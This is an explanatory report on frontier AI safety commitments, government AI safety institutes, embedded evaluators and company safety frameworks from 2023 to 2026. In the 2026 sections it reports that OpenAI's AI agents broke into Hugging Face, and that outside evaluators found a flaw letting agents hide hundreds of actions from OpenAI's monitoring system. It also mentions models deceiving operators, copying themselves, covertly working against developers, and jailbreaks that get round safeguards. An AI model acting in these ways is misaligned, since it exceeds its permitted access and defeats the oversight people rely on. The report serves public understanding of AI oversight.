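# Frontier AI safety commitments and national AI safety institutes

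## What are frontier safety commitments and AI safety institutes?

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in extreme cases, hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce. AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test the same models from outside the companies. Both date from 2023, and at first no law required companies to make the promises or give institutes access to their models. Twenty companies have since signed the best-known set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 (called the Seoul commitments after the summit where governments announced them). More than ten governments have set up a testing body of some kind.

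### Terms

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government, the signatories define *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A chess program falls outside the definition, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. The definition is also relative, so a model can leave the frontier when its competitors improve. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a British government foresight paper, says that in October 2023 the term covered mainly very large transformer neural networks, the design behind ChatGPT. Few companies build such models. When the European Union's code of practice was written, the safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its strictest duties, according to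 their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page.

The Seoul commitments concern *severe risks*, meaning the possibility of very large harm, but do not define the term. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave examples, which the UK government listed in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help a terrorist group make a chemical or biological weapon, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself onto other machines. These arrangements are not aimed at lesser harms, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, even if many people may be hurt.

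*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's protections, so theft of the weights is a major concern for governments. Some companies publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 3 in 2024. A *safeguard* is any measure that reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes, filtering out such requests before they reach the model, limiting who may use it, or securing the weights against theft.

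An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might give it two hundred questions on laboratory work with viruses and compare its score with that of trained virologists. In *red-teaming*, people try to make the model or its safeguards fail, for example by recasting a refused request as a scene in a novel. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions and no tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, therefore included full elicitation of a model's abilities among the shared elements of company policies in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

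Evaluations matter most when decisions depend on the results. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a company promises stronger protection, such as the point where a model could give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Companies set out their thresholds in a *safety framework*, a published document on how they will assess and manage severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, every policy that METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds. These thresholds covered abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, self-replicating, and automating AI research.

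*Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation before a model's public release. An institute might receive a model a few weeks early, test it on hacking tasks and report weaknesses to the developer while there is still time to fix them. Models can also pose risks before release, since a thief can steal unreleased weights and a company can use a model internally for months. The *system card* is a report that the developer writes and publishes with a model, covering its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It might give the share of harmful requests that the model refused and the developer's judgment on whether the model has reached a threshold.

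### Why governments asked for promises

In early 2023, a minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen had few people to ask outside the company building it. Companies held the models on their own servers and employed most of the people who understood them. The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute that November. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it described the institute's predecessor, a four-month-old taskforce, as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Existing regulators could not easily do this work. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that many of them lacked resources, powers and technical expertise in AI.

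There was also no law to apply. American agencies could act against unlawful discrimination by an algorithm, but no federal statute governed what a developer had to do about a model that might help build a weapon, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was voluntary, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Officials presented the companies' commitments as a stopgap. When the White House announced a second round of signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it called the commitments a "bridge to government action". British ministers later made the case for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable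 models in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

Safety commitments were an attractive stopgap because they take weeks to negotiate, while a statute usually takes years, and nobody could confidently predict what the next year's models would do. The British institute's stated mission was to prevent surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and its first job was to have tests ready before the models due in 2024 came out.

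These reasons are sound, but governments also wanted the AI industry in their countries. In its launch announcement, the British government spoke of making the country the home of AI safety and seizing the technology's benefits. A voluntary arrangement let ministers act without driving any company away.

### From the White House to New Delhi

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test the security of their models before release, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), does not name a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the commitments. Eight more companies joined in September.

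The first AI Safety Summit followed on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park in England. Its main product was a shared account of AI's risks, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to it. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments agreed that frontier AI posed particular safety risks, through deliberate misuse or unintended failures of control, with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They attributed the risks partly to capabilities that nobody fully understood and that were therefore hard to predict. They considered better understanding urgent because AI was changing at a rapid and uncertain rate and investment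 was accelerating.

The declaration states that developers of unusually powerful systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The signatories encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments also agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in proportion to them, including by developing the public sector's own ability to test. The language is soft ("affirm", "encourage", "resolve"), and the text sets no deadline and no duty that a country could fail to meet. It did give the British institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched on the second day, an international mandate of sorts. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies in the run-up to the summit.

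At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, turned this general responsibility into a specific commitment. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds before the next summit. Governments agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk. China took part in the governments' talks but is not listed among the signatories of the ministers' statement. By then the agenda extended beyond safety, and the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, named the goals of AI governance as safety, innovation and inclusion.

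The focus moved away from safety at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The statement that 60 countries signed covered access to AI, sustainability and energy use as well as safe and trustworthy development. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vice President JD Vance told delegates to put pro-growth policies ahead of safety. The British government said it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought alignment with Washington was part of the reason, which Downing Street denied. British ministers were by then emphasizing security, and their institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart has been called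 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew a broader group of endorsers and focused on adoption. The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the declaration this time, as did China. It initially had 88 endorsing countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the later figure of 91. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the word "safety". One of its seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI", under which the endorsers recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. Alongside the declaration, companies made new promises to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models better in under-represented languages and cultures. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with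 the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, that risks from child safety to loss of control had been raised urgently in the corridors but were left out of the outcome.

This drift comes partly from the larger number of governments involved. Nearly ninety governments can agree on less than 28 can about a technology that a handful of firms possess, and for most of them access to AI is the more immediate problem. Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027 with two priorities, prosperity and safe use, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

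### How the arrangements are meant to work

If a public promise works, it does so by setting a standard before anyone knows whom it will hurt. A company commits in advance to certain protections for any model with a certain ability. When it later has such a model, a launch date and a competitor close behind, employees, journalists, customers and legislators can compare what it does with what it promised. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected roughly this of the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, he predicted that they would speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

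The mechanism works only if the promise is precise enough for a breach to be clear and outsiders can see what the company does. Neither condition is assured. The company chooses the threshold and runs most of the tests, and the Seoul commitments let it change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold details that are commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the announcement but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

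Public testing is meant to give governments their own view of what a model can do, so that developers are not, in the British government's phrase, "marking their own homework". An institute gets access to a model, runs its own evaluations, tells the developer what it found and advises its government. The British government announced its institute as a body for testing, research and advice and gave it no power to stop a release, so the institute's influence depends on developers being willing to listen.

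Safety commitments and safety institutes rely on each other. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider their home governments' evaluations where appropriate, and should share with trusted bodies any information they cannot publish. An institute can check a model against the company's safety framework, and its tests give the public a reason to believe a company that reports no breach. The tests are much less reassuring if companies choose which models an institute can examine and for how long.

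### What would count as success

People who argue about whether any of this works often have different questions in mind. One is whether companies have kept their promises. The Seoul signatories, for example, agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit, but checking whether they did so still takes some judgement. METR's March 2025 edition links to documents from IBM and Samsung Electronics, yet neither company is among the twelve that METR credited with a published frontier safety policy that December.

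A company can keep a commitment without changing its behaviour. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, months before the Seoul commitments, so the framework's existence is not evidence that those commitments influenced OpenAI. Showing that a company changed its behaviour requires some idea of what it would have done otherwise. Useful evidence would be a launch that a company delayed because of a threshold, or a flaw that an institute found and the developer then fixed. Comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed would be better still, but most of the leading developers signed, so there are hardly any companies to compare them with.

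These measures are meant to reduce harm, which is by far the hardest effect to observe. If, for illustration, the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 2% a year without the measures and 1% with them, the probability of three years without a catastrophe would be about 94% without the measures and 97% with them. Three such years would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the measures work. It would take more than a century without a catastrophe before that record was three times as likely with the measures as without them.

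Researchers have to rely on intermediate measures, such as whether breaking a model's safeguards takes an expert ten minutes or ten hours, and whether that time grows after an institute reports a weakness. A longer time makes that model harder to misuse. Whether fewer people are harmed also depends on how many would-be attackers give up, and on whether they could do just as well with another model that has weaker safeguards or published weights.

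## What did the companies promise?

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides in advance how much danger from a model is too much and promises to stay below that level. The text is about a thousand words long, and a few phrases determine how much freedom a company keeps.

### Who signed in Seoul, and by when they had to act

Nine of the first 16 signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government added more names on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that these were the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known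 developers, is not on the list, but it and 16 other Chinese companies made a domestic pledge in December 2024 that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul text.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. This was the only commitment with a deadline. The companies also affirmed eight measures that they described as current best practice. They would red-team their models internally and externally, work toward sharing information, protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders, and encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. They would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what each model can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for. They would also research societal risks and use frontier AI to help address the world's greatest challenges.

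### The eight undertakings

The new part of the text is eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes". Five of the paragraphs fall under the first outcome, which is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks.

Paragraph I commits a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. It should also take account, "as appropriate", of results from outside evaluators and the company's home government (the government of the country where it has its headquarters). The phrase occurs four times in the commitments, each time leaving the company to judge what is appropriate.

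In paragraph II, each company promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also promises to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if not, how close it is. The company should seek input on its thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold can be based on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

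Two companies can therefore set quite different thresholds for the same danger. One might act when a model could help a biology student make a known virus, and another only when it could help an expert design a new one. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the UK government's announcement that thresholds need to be interoperable, but the companies did not promise that.

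In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and in paragraph V companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

Only paragraph VI covers the second outcome, accountability. In it, companies promise to follow the first five paragraphs and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so. This accountability is internal, and the paragraph gives outsiders no part in it.

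The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, a company agrees to tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company makes this judgment itself. It should still share what it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, it agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its models and check that it follows its framework. A company can comply with this paragraph by saying that no outsider checks its framework, although it has separately affirmed external red-teaming of its models as best practice.

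### The promise to hold back a model

Paragraph IV contains the strongest wording in the text. Companies promise to set out the processes they intend to follow if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold, and to keep developing and deploying the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. In the UK government's announcement, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, spoke of companies agreeing to set out "red lines".

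Suppose, for example, that a company's threshold is a model that could help someone with basic training make a pathogen, and tests show that its new model can. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, add filters or restrict access, and then reassess the risk. If it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it can release the model without breaking its promise. The ban applies only if the company concludes that no combination of safeguards would be enough, and by that point it may have spent a great deal of money on the model. An outside expert with the same test results might think the filters are too easy to evade, but the commitments give that expert no say in the decision.

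The paragraph is still firmer than it might have been, because it covers development as well as release and has no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead with something equally dangerous.

The preamble weakens this commitment, however. The signatories say that because the science is changing, their approaches "(as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", provided that they explain the change publicly and give reasons. Read literally, this includes paragraph IV. Only the outcomes stay fixed, and they are very general: manage risks effectively, be accountable, and be appropriately transparent. A company could raise a threshold a week before its next model would have crossed it, publish a scientific reason, and still comply with the text. A competitor's launch would be a weaker justification, since the clause refers only to the state of the science.

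Some flexibility made sense in May 2024, when nobody knew how to measure most of these risks well. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto saw the flexibility as one of the commitments' merits, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the company was particularly glad of the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. But the flexibility also leaves very few things a company can clearly fail to do. Missing the Paris deadline or changing course without saying so would be clear failures, but most other disputes would depend on the company's own judgement.

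### The White House commitments of 2023

Much of the Seoul text came from the eight commitments that the White House had obtained in 2023. The eight best practices that the signatories affirmed in Seoul cover the same subjects in the same order. The thresholds, the framework and the promise to hold back a model were new.

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Several of these companies, such as Adobe and Palantir, never signed the Seoul commitments.

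The American text is more specific about what to test for. The first commitment lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, a model's control of physical or other systems, and wider effects on society. The second covers sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. But no company had to say beforehand what result would be too dangerous, so a company could run every test, find something alarming and release the model without breaking its commitments.

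Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments also covered fewer models than their title suggests. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders would have had no duties under that version. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best, which brought in the companies behind the frontier. Neither version covered models already on the market.

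Wang and colleagues had to break the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies on them, because the text did not say what would count as fulfilment. They note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well and leave no public evidence of it. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they remained in effect after the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

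### New Delhi and a change of subject

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies pledged to provide usage data and to test their models in under-represented languages and cultures. The data should help policymakers follow AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and the testing should make models more reliable outside English-speaking markets. The pledges have little to do with severe risk, and neither sets a threshold or limits what a company may release.

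It is also less clear who made them. In Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket but referred to the rest only as "leading frontier AI companies". Nolan reported no deadline and no procedure for checking. The first pledge is easy to check anyway, because anyone can see whether a company has published usage data. The second, to "strengthen" testing, is much harder to hold anyone to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

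### Evaluators inside the companies

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", committing Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge on 12 September, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

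An embedded evaluator works inside the company, whereas earlier outside testers usually received a finished or nearly finished model and tested what it could do. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. They can also verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. This would address the largest gap in the Seoul text, under which the company is usually the only judge of its own thresholds.

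The pledge does not specify what a company must do with the findings or what "employee-like" means. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The warning is sound, although Apollo had an interest in generous terms because it is an evaluation organisation and later became one of OpenAI's assessors.

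### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, are not on the list.

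The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
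2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The third layer goes further than the Seoul text, in which companies affirm external red-teaming of their models but leave open whether any outsider checks that they follow their own frameworks. In other respects the accord asks for less, since none of its four layers includes a threshold or a promise to hold back a model. The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, so a company could pass with weak controls if they work as designed. The auditor's reports go to the board, and the four layers do not mention publishing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord*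 notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to work out standards.

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard points out that it is not a new law. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and say they will carry them out whether or not a law requires it. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw the accord's "self-policing" as a change of direction from the president's June order, which called for a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

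| Date | Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 7 companies; 8 more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Red-teaming, security for model weights, marking of AI content, public reports on models | Immediate effect, until regulation covers the same issues | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies; 4 more by February 2025 | Thresholds for severe risk; no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | Safety framework by the Paris summit, February 2025 | The companies' own public reporting |
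| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Indian developers and global frontier companies | Anonymised usage data; better testing across languages and cultures | None reported | None reported |
| September 2026 | Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | None reported | The evaluators' published findings, with redactions |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None reported | An outside auditor or evaluator working with each company |

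### What had come of the 2026 pledges by December

OpenAI had tried a version of embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building, but could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified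 the fixes.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted information.

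Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The money may speed up that work, but an evaluator with a large commercial partnership is less obviously independent than one without. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that they choose who evaluates them.

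OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

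Most of the criticism concerned access to people. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes the programme a poor channel for anyone with a private worry about a model. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

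In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The terms support his judgement, since the accord calls only for an outside assessment of whether controls work, and four assessors with limited tasks can provide one. An employee, by contrast, can talk to colleagues without asking permission. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz noted, did not mention the earlier pledge.

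Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Apollo has won some protection for what it publishes. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

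## How does a company safety framework work?

An embedded evaluator checking whether a company is keeping its promises has to start with the company's safety framework, because the Seoul commitments leave nearly all the detail to it. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September.

Companies revise these documents often, so the version matters. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal duties and still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following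 Hugging Face Incident* used the milder word "evolve", so it is unclear how much will change. METR's December 2025 comparison covers version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### Threat models and thresholds

A company starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause a disaster with an AI model's help and how. For example, a chemistry graduate with a laboratory might want to make a nerve agent but be unable to get one step of the synthesis to work. An AI model that can work out why the reaction keeps failing might help this person complete that step, so the company should test for that ability. A model that can only recite a toxicology textbook gives the graduate nothing that a library would not.

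OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, roughly the three threat models that METR found most common. Google DeepMind also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and misalignment. Anthropic has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although it tests its models' hacking skills. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the higher of its two cyber levels.

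The company then has to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to complete them. These minimums become its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. OpenAI sets two levels for each danger. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

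### Drawing out what a model can do

To assess the biological weapons risk of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert red-teaming, automated tests and two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. In an uplift trial, researchers compare the results of people who attempt a task with the model's help with those of people who attempt it without. This measures what a person could do with the model, which is what a threshold is about, more directly than an automated test does, but it is slow and needs volunteers with the right background.

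The results depend heavily on how testers use the model. Getting the best performance out of it is called elicitation. Chain-of-thought prompting, a basic technique, has the model reason in steps before it answers. In best-of-N sampling, the tester collects several answers and keeps the best. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem on 5% of attempts. A tester who asks once will probably see a failure, but an attacker who can recognise a correct answer can try many times and needs only one success. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

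Companies do not always take these steps. Anthropic (2026) says in its policy's running history that some evaluations in the first year lacked basic techniques such as these two. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and began to track the gaps.

Models also change between tests, as developers train them further and give them better tools. Anthropic at first tested every three months, but found that this made its teams' evaluations frequent rather than thorough. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Under its current policy, it analyses the risks of any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of concluding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

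### Safeguards and the security of the weights

Once a model reaches a threshold, a company needs both deployment safeguards, which stop customers from misusing it, and security for the weights.

In October 2024 Anthropic described how it planned to combine safeguards at its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Access controls would adjust the protections to the user, so that a vetted research group could get answers that the public could not. Classifiers, separate models trained to spot dangerous content, would check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would review conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. Anthropic would also look for new jailbreaks (tricks that get round the safeguards) and quickly retrain the classifiers in response. To protect the model's weights, it planned to require more than one person to authorise access and to plant fake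 weights that would expose intruders.

A company also has to decide which attackers it is defending against. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that the danger from weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests, is more likely than theft to give them that access. The argument depends on theft being unlikely, since a thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

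The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on which of its two levels a model reaches. As METR quotes the framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it needs security controls while it develops the model. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development even if it does not plan to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document was not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The objection is fair, since the wording would not settle a dispute about whether a filter was good enough.

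### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks safety requires of every frontier developer. Its central table lists the four thresholds in the left column, the company's own plan for each in the middle, and its recommendations for the whole industry on the right. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

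The table shows that Anthropic promises less than it believes the world needs, and that the gap widens as the danger grows. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard continuously, though it gives no guarantee. For novel weapons, it recommends industry-wide protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. This would probably mean SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

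Anthropic explains the gap as a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

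The rewrite also replaced fixed lists of future controls, which Anthropic had come to consider too rigid. A developer should now make a "strong argument" that, for instance, small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers, probably under regulation.

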